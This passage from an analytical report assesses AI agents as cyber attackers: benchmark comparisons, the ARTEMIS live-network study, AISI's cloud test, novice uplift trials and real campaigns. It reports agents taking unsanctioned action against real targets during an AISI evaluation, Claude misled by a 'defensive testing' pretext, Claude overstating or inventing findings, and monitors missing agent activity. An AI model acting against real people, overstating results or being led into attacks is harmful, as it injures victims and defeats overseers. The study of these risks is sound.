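For example, ARTEMIS found server-management systems that accepted a default password or none. Detection and exploitation each rated 3 and the flaw was critical, so the finding earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. ARTEMIS also reported a critical weakness in the servers that translate machine names into addresses, rated 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation. The published totals suggest that ARTEMIS verified this weakness but did not exploit it, so it would earn 2 − 1.6 + 8 = 8.4 points instead of 18.

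The formula gives more credit for a clever way in than for an easy one, although both are equally valuable to the customer in ordinary penetration testing. It also doesn't penalize false reports, which a company would count against the tester if it had to investigate each one.

### Results

The table shows nine of the 15 testers that earned any points.

| Place | Tester | Valid reports | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
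|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Professional (lowest score) | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
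| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and 82% of its reports were valid. Its rank doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring formula, because it also comes second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. But it led third place by only 5.2 points, and it would have dropped to third or fourth if the judges had rejected any one of its five critical findings. It is therefore safer to say that it did about as well as the best people in this group than to say that it came second.

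The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour. The version that used GPT-5 cost $18.21 an hour, but it came seventh, and barely half of its reports were valid. Some outlets, including Euronews (2025), reported the second place and the $18 rate together, as if both belonged to the same version.

Lin and colleagues compare these prices with about $60 an hour for a professional, which is the average US salary divided by working hours. On that basis, the better version of ARTEMIS saves almost nothing. But a customer pays much more than the salary. Lin and colleagues paid their own participants about $200 an hour, which is within the usual range for testing companies. At the study's rates, a valid report cost about $290 from a professional, $66 from the better version of ARTEMIS and $30 from the cheaper one. These figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched the agent and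 the staff who had to sort valid reports from false ones.

Sorting ARTEMIS's valid reports from its invalid ones takes real work. The university accepted 69 of the professionals' 71 reports but only 15 of the 22 from the two ARTEMIS runs, even though the triage module had already tried to reproduce every flaw. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page. Anyone looking at a browser would have noticed this immediately, but a program that repeats the same request and reads the same code will not catch the mistake.

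### What the people found and ARTEMIS missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows computer through a device that displays the computer's screen in a web browser. ARTEMIS, which works by typing commands, had trouble with the graphical page. It instead looked up known flaws in the device's software, reported minor configuration errors and moved on, missing the chance to take over the computer.

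The best professionals also tended to stay on a machine after breaking into it and look for a way further into the network. ARTEMIS usually submitted what it had found and moved on to the next lead.

To test whether ARTEMIS had missed flaws because it lacked the skill, the researchers reran the GPT-5 version on four of them with hints. The hints had five levels, from a detailed description to only the machine's address, and each attempt could last up to two hours. ARTEMIS found each flaw at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty is recognising where a flaw might be, rather than the technical work of exploiting it.

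Limited evidence supports this. ARTEMIS succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts, but in only 1 of the 8 attempts with the two weakest levels of hint. It found a flaw in a login page's database query only when given the most detailed hint. It made only one attempt per flaw at each hint level, and more help did not always produce a better result. In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 did considerably better when told which pages to look at, but still failed on most of the flaws.

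### What ARTEMIS found and the people missed

Six professionals broke into a server through its management page. An older server had the same weakness, but the professionals gave up on it because its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open the page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in using a command-line tool that could skip the check that had stopped the professionals. Working without a graphical interface helped ARTEMIS here, though it had kept ARTEMIS out of the Windows computer.

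ARTEMIS also leaves fewer leads unexplored. One of the strongest professionals noticed a directory server in the scan results and made a note to investigate it later, but never did. ARTEMIS found that the server accepted queries without a login and followed this up immediately.

Stamina also helped ARTEMIS. According to Jones, only ARTEMIS was still submitting vulnerabilities after eight and a half hours, and only one professional was still doing so after eight. An agent that can start eight more investigations whenever a scan produces eight leads has an advantage on a network of 8,000 machines, most of which one person won't have time to look at in ten hours. The network had many vulnerabilities to find. The professionals together reported 49 different ones, most of which were each found by only one or two people.

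### The other agents

The researchers also ran six existing agents (counting CyAgent, a simple research agent, once for each of its two models), and none did well. Claude Code and MAPTA, a system designed for attacking websites, refused the task. Incalmo stalled while surveying the network. Codex stopped after 17 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, and both mostly reported the kind of flaw a scanner finds.

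Using the same model, GPT-5, Codex scored 38.6, CyAgent 19.4 and the cheaper version of ARTEMIS 53.2. The scaffold evidently mattered a great deal on this network, mainly because it kept the model working. It also affected refusals, as Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task in Claude Code but carried it out in ARTEMIS. Jones reports that the team achieved this with detailed professional instructions and no special tricks.

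Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to the strength of the models. But the versions also differed in whether the supervisor changed between sessions, and each ran only once. Agents' results in other tests varied considerably between runs, so the study can't show whether the gap came from the models, the supervisor or chance.

### How far the comparison holds

The researchers acknowledge that ten people and a single run of each agent are too few for statistical tests. The participants were volunteers with varying experience. The one who placed first had surveyed the university's public systems before receiving a machine to work from, which gave that person a head start on the others and on ARTEMIS.

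ARTEMIS may have had a head start of its own. According to an appendix, the researchers compared one ARTEMIS run with a strong participant's work and designed the second version of the scaffold based on that comparison. If the scored runs used this version, the agent had benefited from lessons learned on the same network.

Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which normally lasts one or two weeks. A person may need several days to understand a network well enough to combine small weaknesses into a serious attack. The time limit probably favours an agent that can scan and investigate in parallel from the start. A longer test might favour either the professionals or the agent, which doesn't get tired.

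The university's IT staff also knew about the study, and they manually approved flagged actions that would normally have been blocked. A range like The Last Ones has no defenders, whereas Stanford had working defences that would have interrupted some of the attacks had the staff not intervened. The scores therefore measure how well people and agents find flaws, but not how far they would have got without the staff's cooperation.

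It would be fairer to call the network large and ordinary, with a reasonable maintenance programme, than to call it hardened, as Jones does. All ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability within ten hours, and several of the most serious flaws were default passwords. Being ordinary makes the network more representative of real organisations than Zero Energy, though a university has to stay more open than most companies.

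All the models date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what an agent could do at the end of 2026. ARTEMIS would probably do better with a newer model, but nobody can repeat the experiment exactly because the university has fixed the flaws. Lin and colleagues hope to build copies of such networks for later tests.

### Had benchmarks understated the danger?

The study claims that earlier tests underestimated AI agents. Leading models had solved about half of Cybench or less, and some evaluators had concluded that the models posed no general threat. Jones, whose company Gray Swan sells security testing for AI systems, writes that the gap between benchmark scores and real ability "is larger than most realize".

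The best support for this comes from running GPT-5 on Cybench in two scaffolds. It scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, which would be a difference of one task if the researchers used 37 of the 40. But on Stanford's network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent with the same model. Planning, memory and persistence matter little in a short exercise on a single machine, so it can't show what a better scaffold adds. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5 only in CyAgent would have badly underestimated it.

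A mediocre Cybench score is compatible with a high place on the live network. Cybench counts every task, including those chosen to be difficult. On a network of 8,000 machines, an attacker can ignore the difficult ones and look for a forgotten device with a default password. The comparison suggests that a real attack may require less skill than a benchmark does, as well as that the agents were more skilled than people thought.

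Other results from the same study show that benchmarks can also overstate ability. Incalmo had succeeded in nearly all of its developers' own networks but found nothing at Stanford. Benchmarks can also rank models in the wrong order. In CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench by 45.9% to 35%, but scored slightly lower on the live network. Conde and colleagues argue that narrow tests can lead a buyer to choose an agent that fails on realistic targets or to reject a useful one. The Stanford figures fit this view better than the claim that benchmarks consistently understate ability.

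### A test on AISI's own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in 2026 in which AI models attacked a copy of the platform that AISI's own researchers use, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. The copy was a staging environment, where engineers try out changes. It had the same defences as the working platform but no real data.

The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and tried to gain more privileges, read other researchers' data or steal passwords and keys. AISI used three methods. A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an autonomous agent attacked the running system, and a security researcher directed the model and approved each action in advance.

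Reviewing the code produced the most reports of serious flaws and the most noise. An engineer who knew the platform found that many of the model's findings were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate compromises, and safeguards elsewhere in the code already protected against others. The method was the easiest to start but took the most human time, because only the most experienced engineers could judge the reports.

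Both other methods led to a previously unknown flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. By combining five steps, an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

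The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a related exercise in which nine British government organisations searched their public code for a month. The search produced 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were problems that the organisations already knew about and had contained, so the cost per new flaw was higher. Like AISI's engineers, the teams found that the agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them.

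### What monitoring noticed

The staging environment had the same detection systems as the working platform, which makes AISI's exercise one of the few tests of whether existing monitoring detects an AI attacker. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has a small sensor on each host, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour as abnormal, including repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected traffic leaving the environment.

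A company with only the basic system might therefore have learned nothing. The advanced system did better, but nobody was trying to stop the agent, so it is unclear whether the system's alerts would have come in time to stop it. A staging environment probably has less ordinary activity than a working platform, so odd behaviour may be easier to spot there.

Monitoring has also caught agents acting against real targets. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The word "sustained" suggests that the agents had been active for some time before the team noticed the transfers.

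Decoys may give an earlier warning. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports on 951 attacks by ten models in a test environment on Amazon's cloud, which contained decoys called canaries. The models took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator privileges. In 95.9% of runs, a canary triggered an alert first, typically eight minutes before the attacker's first critical action. The figures come from Tracebit, which sells such decoys, and they measure only the warning, not the response. Eight minutes is enough for software to lock an account automatically, but a person who has to read the alert and decide what to disconnect could easily take longer.

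## Novices with AI agents and attacks on record

Skilled researchers set up ARTEMIS and the agents that attacked AISI's cloud platform, and could recognize a good result. A would-be criminal with no training lacks that expertise. To measure how much AI adds to such a person's ability, researchers have to give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. They call the difference uplift.

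### A trial with 157 people

AISI commissioned a randomised trial of this kind from RAND, a US research non-profit. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools and half did not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three attack chains covering network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

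AI made little measurable difference. Nearly everyone failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimates for completing chains were generally not statistically significant. A comparison of all 157 people would have a margin of error of up to about 16 points, and the margin for novices alone would be larger, so a substantial benefit for novices on easy attacks can't be ruled out.

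Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them more by giving them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, than by helping with every later task. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences weren't significant either. These comparisons also leave out everyone who failed, so they would understate the gain in speed if AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly.

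The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports a different pattern in a large competition, where the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 capture-the-flag challenges. Experienced teams did much better with agents, while less-skilled teams did worse, possibly because beginners find it harder to notice when an agent is wrong. The teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results.

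### The same challenges with an agent

RAND's participants used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand its advice and carry it out themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which can run commands itself. They used the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, which were publicly available in April 2026.

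Claude Code solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only to deal with unresponsive processes.

The second study had no new control group. The people who worked without AI in the first trial provide a rough baseline, since the challenges were the same. Nearly all of them failed the harder chains, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from newer models and how much from letting the model act on its own. Although every challenge was solved, the agent might not solve each one on every attempt.

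Novices did not operate Claude Code in the second study either. Sperisen and colleagues infer that novices could have done so because the agent needed so little guidance. The inference is reasonable for these challenges, but a person attacking a real company also has to choose a target, avoid being identified and turn the access into money. The challenges were also much easier than a long attack. Opus 4.6 solved all of them but did not complete The Last Ones in any of its ten runs.

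Sperisen and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to assume unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon. Neither study tested well-defended systems, so the evidence that unskilled people could exploit those is much weaker.

### Using another attacker's progress

In the second study, one AI model used the progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues call this a piggy-back attack. They warn that if an organisation only partly repairs a system after a break-in, another agent may get in faster and more cheaply than benchmarks would predict. Investigators would also have trouble working out which intruder did what.

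The observation doesn't establish how often agents can do this, but criminals already deal with hidden access that other attackers have planted. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found scripts for removing such access on a server that an attacker had left exposed.

Piggy-backing can also spoil a test. If a second model starts from a machine that the first has already compromised, its time and cost will make it look more capable than it is. Happe and Cito advise rebuilding the network after every run, which prevents this.

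Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders. They argue that capture-the-flag tasks are close to saturation and that ranges of passive machines may soon be too. Testing only attacks also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. But tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and a model's score would depend partly on how good the defenders were.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

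Real attacks face defenders but are not designed to be measured. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

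People chose the targets and built the framework that divided the attack into tasks. They told Claude it was doing defensive testing for legitimate security companies. Claude then surveyed the networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords, moved between systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. It needed human approval before exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords to move further or making the final choice of what data to take.

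Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It infers this high autonomy partly from the speed of the requests, which reached several per second. That speed is good evidence that no person was typing the commands, but it doesn't show how much Claude and the operator each contributed. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Time alone understates the operator's contribution, because those minutes included the decision to attack.

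Claude also made the attackers' work harder because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work or "secret" information that was already public. The operators had to check its findings, much as Stanford's staff had to check ARTEMIS's reports.

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI that the attackers used. The company named no victims and published no network addresses or other traces that outside investigators could use to look for the same intruders. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS, describes the operation's actual impact as unknown and the case as apparently the first public example of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets. Anthropic's account supports calling the targets "high-value" more than "well-defended",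 because it gives little detail about the victims' security.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. This conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's account, in which people approved the main steps and checked the results. But it is out of date as a general statement about what models can do, because several models have completed The Last Ones without help.

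### The ConnectWise attack

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other businesses' computers, so an intruder in its systems may be able to reach many of its customers. In October 2026, attackers used stolen credentials from its backup service to try to enter customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it links to China. ConnectWise, relying partly on information from Microsoft, agreed that a group aligned with the Chinese state appeared responsible.

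The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests. According to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026), ARTEX automatically surveyed targets, guessed passwords and misused applications that customers had already authorised. The human role is less clear, because ConnectWise had not explained how the attackers first obtained the credentials, the step that made the rest possible.

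The results suggest how much depended on that step. Before the ConnectWise attack became public, password-guessing attempts from the same group's infrastructure had targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*, Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins, about 460 per account, and saw no successful ones. The group did gain access to some customers with the stolen credentials. The agents may have been fast and persistent, but the number of attempts is weak evidence of skill because ordinary software can also try thousands of logins.

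The most quoted number from the attack, more than 2,250 customer environments, is easy to misread as a count of successful break-ins. Microsoft's text, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, describes mostly failed attempts to sign in to those environments. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft researchers as saying that the group used the framework to "reach" them. By November, Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* was describing an attack that "enabled access" to all 2,250.

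The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is about 7% of the environments the group tried. Microsoft warned that a successful login didn't necessarily mean the attackers had read or taken data. It also found that some intrusions in the wider campaign went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

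The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. Storm-0940 is poor evidence for that claim. Microsoft says the group has been active since 2021, so it evidently knew how to attack companies before ARTEX existed.

### More than 100 company websites

The best evidence of what agents did in a real attack comes from criminals who left their own tools exposed. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen unprotected copies of Cairn, an open-source system for coordinating AI agents, being used for malicious activity, and could watch the attacks in progress. The most active operator wrote in Chinese and began attacking online shops on 25 September 2026. A Reuters story, republished as NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, reports that this operator's agents tried to break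 into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at over 100.

The operator chose the kind of target and wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The instructions outlined preferred ways of getting in, so the operator was probably not a complete novice. The agents did nearly everything else, typically working for about 23 hours on each successful intrusion. After failing to break into one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel and reported getting in through it after hours of trial and error. Fagerland had assumed that such agents needed at least some supervision.

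Reuters examined the Cairn records independently and identified some of the victims. Farm-equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attackers had reached only a separate product-support site. Engine maker Cummins was still investigating a possible attack on a supplier's website. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins. Reuters could not determine how much data, if any, the attackers had taken.

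These replies make the case much better documented than Anthropic's, but they cover only a few of the 100 or more reported intrusions. The news site The Next Web could not independently confirm all the intrusions, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Tests with false flags have shown that an agent's record of its own success is not always reliable.

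Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful intrusion, based on estimated usage rather than a bill. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that it is also hard to determine which models the operator used. The name of a software component suggests that the operator used Claude Code with a cheap DeepSeek model.

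A separate credit-card theft cost more per target. The security company Gambit estimated that examining a target with AI cost an average of $25.46, according to Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026). NorForge's estimate for an average attempt, including failures, was about $5, as *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* reports. The attacker used Cairn to break in and Strix to look for weaknesses. Conde and colleagues had tested Strix on deliberately vulnerable applications, so at least one agent from the published tests has been used in a real crime. The attacker obtained details of more than 600,000 valid cards from two companies.

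### Why incident records don't give a success rate

To calculate a success rate, an investigator needs the number of attacks and the number that succeeded. Organisations rarely know either. An agent that scans a company's website and gets no further may look like any other automated scanner, and the company has little reason to report it. A successful intruder may also go unnoticed.

NorForge's records come closest to giving a success rate because they include failures. They cover 1,269 attack projects by three groups, with an average rate of about 10%, according to *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*. But the groups had different goals and chose targets that suited them. Researchers discovered them because they carelessly left their control panels open to the internet. Cases discovered this way leave out attackers who protect their own systems, and those attackers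 may be more successful.

Investigators often can't tell what the AI contributed. A login attempt looks much the same to the victim whether an agent, an ordinary script or a person made it. An attacker can also use AI to write a tool without leaving any sign of the AI in the victim's logs. According to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the security company TrendAI investigated an operation that used 44 AI agents to test at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, but could not identify the agents' models.

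Companies define autonomy differently, even when the use of AI is certain. In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used on real targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. In November, Google reported attackers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". Their system compared web applications before and after security updates, then wrote and ran exploits for the flaws it found. A person had still built the system, and a note in its configuration described it as a pilot.

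An AI company sees only how people use its own models, as Anthropic acknowledges about the 2025 campaign. Its later summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), covers 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and describes them as only a subset of the total. Attackers who meet refusals can switch to models they run themselves, which no AI company can monitor. One hacker did this after commercial models repeatedly refused to attack targets, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*. With better safeguards, the number of attacks an AI company sees could therefore fall by more than the number that happen.

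Counting attack tools instead of attacks can mislead, because some of the tools may not work. After official fixes for two flaws came out in October 2026, hundreds of supposed proofs of concept that did not work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one. Google cites them as an example of the AI-written exploits that now waste defenders' time.

Published counts of the same campaign can also differ greatly. The security company CrowdStrike investigated Vapor Panda, another Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX. iAfrica reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* puts the number of breached targets at about 140 and attributes that figure to CrowdStrike. If there were 200 targets, the success rate would be at least 4.5% by the first count and about 70% by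 the second.
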